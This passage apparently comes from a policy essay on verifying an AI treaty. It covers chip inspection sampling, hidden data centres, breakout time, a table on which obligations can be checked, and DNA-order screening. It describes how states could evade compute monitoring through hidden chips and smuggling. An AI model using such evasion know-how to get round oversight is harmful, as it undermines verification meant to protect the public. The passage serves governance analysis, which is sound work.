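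Checking chips at declared sites is fairly easy. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and 5% of them lack the required features. If inspectors test 60 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that lacks them. If only 0.5% lack them, the chance falls to 26%, so inspectors would need a larger sample.

Hidden sites are much harder to monitor, as they were in Iraq. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in training, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. If the world had 5 million such chips, inspectors could account for 99.98% of them and still miss enough to break the treaty within a month. People already smuggle chips past export controls, so a count that exact is unlikely.

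A higher limit would be easier to verify. The same 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors could concentrate on finding hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips. Those sites use a lot of electricity and need large deliveries of equipment. But a higher limit permits more capable models, and it would become less protective each year as methods improve.

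Scher and colleagues are optimistic that several sources of evidence together would be enough, including sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Their account of the methods supports a more mixed picture:

| What a treaty might require | How well inspectors could check it |
|---|---|
| A declared data centre has the chips its owner reported | Well, if they can enter and count |
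| New advanced chips go only to declared sites | Fairly well, because few companies make them |
| Nobody has a large hidden data centre | Partly, using intelligence, electricity data and informants |
| Owners use chips to run existing models, not to train new ones | Only with continuing physical access; remote methods are at an early stage |
| Nobody does forbidden research | Poorly, mainly through interviews and whistleblowers |

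Inspectors also need time to respond to what they find. If a state with 100,000 H100s openly left the draft treaty, it could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours, again at 40% of full speed. Three months' notice would help little unless inspectors controlled the chips throughout. Scher and colleagues accept that this "breakout time" is short if the chips still exist, while destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend it to a decade or more.

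For the pathogen example, states could begin with a duty that is easier to observe, such as requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that states could do this without a new treaty, by clarifying that screening is already required by the Biological Weapons Convention and by Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Even this clarification would be hard to agree on in the present political climate.

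Members could check one another's DNA suppliers by placing test orders for harmless sequences that should raise an alarm. They could test publicly available AI models by asking for help that a safe model should refuse. Neither test requires access to a laboratory or a data centre. But the tests would not cover a state that makes its own DNA in a military laboratory, or a model that its developer never releases.
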